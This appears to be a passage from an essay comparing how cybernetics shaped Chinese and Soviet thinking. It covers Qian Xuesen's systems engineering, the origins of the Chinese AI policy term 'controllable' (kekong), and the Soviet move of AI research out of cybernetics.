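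Qian's approach later became known as systems engineering, and he extended it from missiles to society. ChinaFile's *American-Trained Rocket Scientist Who Shaped China's Surveillance System* describes his plan to train economists, psychologists and other experts in systems science to build models that could predict and optimise social change. The Central Party School began to teach his ideas in the early 1990s. Boing Boing (2018) traces the one-child policy to the systems thinking of Qian's protégés, but confirming that would require evidence that their models, rather than existing worries about population, persuaded the leadership.

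Treating society as a system to optimise means seeing it as something to control, but the Chinese engineers who use the word "cybernetics" today don't see their systems only that way. In *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) list cybernetics, including Qian's engineering version, among the four theories behind their design for communication networks. They use it for feedback control, but they also want the networks to perceive, understand what users intend and evolve by themselves.

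### The word "controllable" in Chinese policy

Chinese AI policy uses "controllable" (*kekong*) in two main senses. One is that people stay in command of AI. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 called for safe, reliable and controllable AI, and national ethical norms issued in September 2021 added that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. A revised safety framework of September 2025 included preventing loss of control among its principles. The other sense is that China depends less on foreign technology, which was Xi Jinping's aim when he called in April 2025 for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software.

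An official could call a machine *kekong*, or controllable, without having heard of Wiener or Qian, because *kongzhi* is the ordinary Chinese word for control. *Kekong* shares a character with *kongzhilun* ("theory of control"), the Chinese name for cybernetics, but that alone doesn't show that this vocabulary came from cybernetics.

In control engineering, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. Suppose one pipe fills and drains two identical tanks at the same rate. If their levels start out equal, the pipe can't make them unequal, so the tanks aren't controllable in this sense. But anyone can still shut the pipe, which is the kind of control the 2021 norms require. In the supply sense, whether the tanks are controllable depends on who makes the pipe.

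The claim that the policy term came from cybernetics is therefore unproven. Officials could have come across Qian's ideas at the Central Party School, but showing that they took the term from him would require a draft, a citation or a drafter's recollection.

### Other differences between the countries

The Soviet and Chinese governments were already trying to run their economies from the centre, so they would have had a use for control systems even without Wiener. Peters argues that when Wiener's ideas appeared in Russian, they seemed to restate things the Soviet state already understood. Military work also mattered, since Kitov, Berg, Germogen Pospelov and Qian all came to the subject through weapons or the armed forces. But Wiener did too, so military need doesn't explain well any difference between these two countries and the United States.

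Translation may have biased the comparison. The Russian word *upravlenie* can mean either controlling a machine or managing an organisation, so a Soviet engineer could use the same word for guiding missiles and running factories. The Chinese name for cybernetics includes the word for control, while the English name comes from an obscure Greek word for steersman.

Soviet and Western researchers were also in contact with each other. McCarthy and Minsky served with Berg on the committee of an international AI conference in Soviet Georgia in 1975. In an abstract on *History of Cybernetics*, Gerovitch finds that Soviet and Western cyberneticians used very similar mathematical models and differed mainly in the political and cultural meaning they gave them.

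Perhaps the strongest sign that the name mattered comes from the end of the Soviet period. The Academy moved AI from the cybernetics council to computer science after 1986, and Kirtchik reports that researchers then talked less about control systems and more about "intelligent systems". But reformers were turning from central planning to markets in the same years, so the new vocabulary may have had more to do with the economy than with the council's name.
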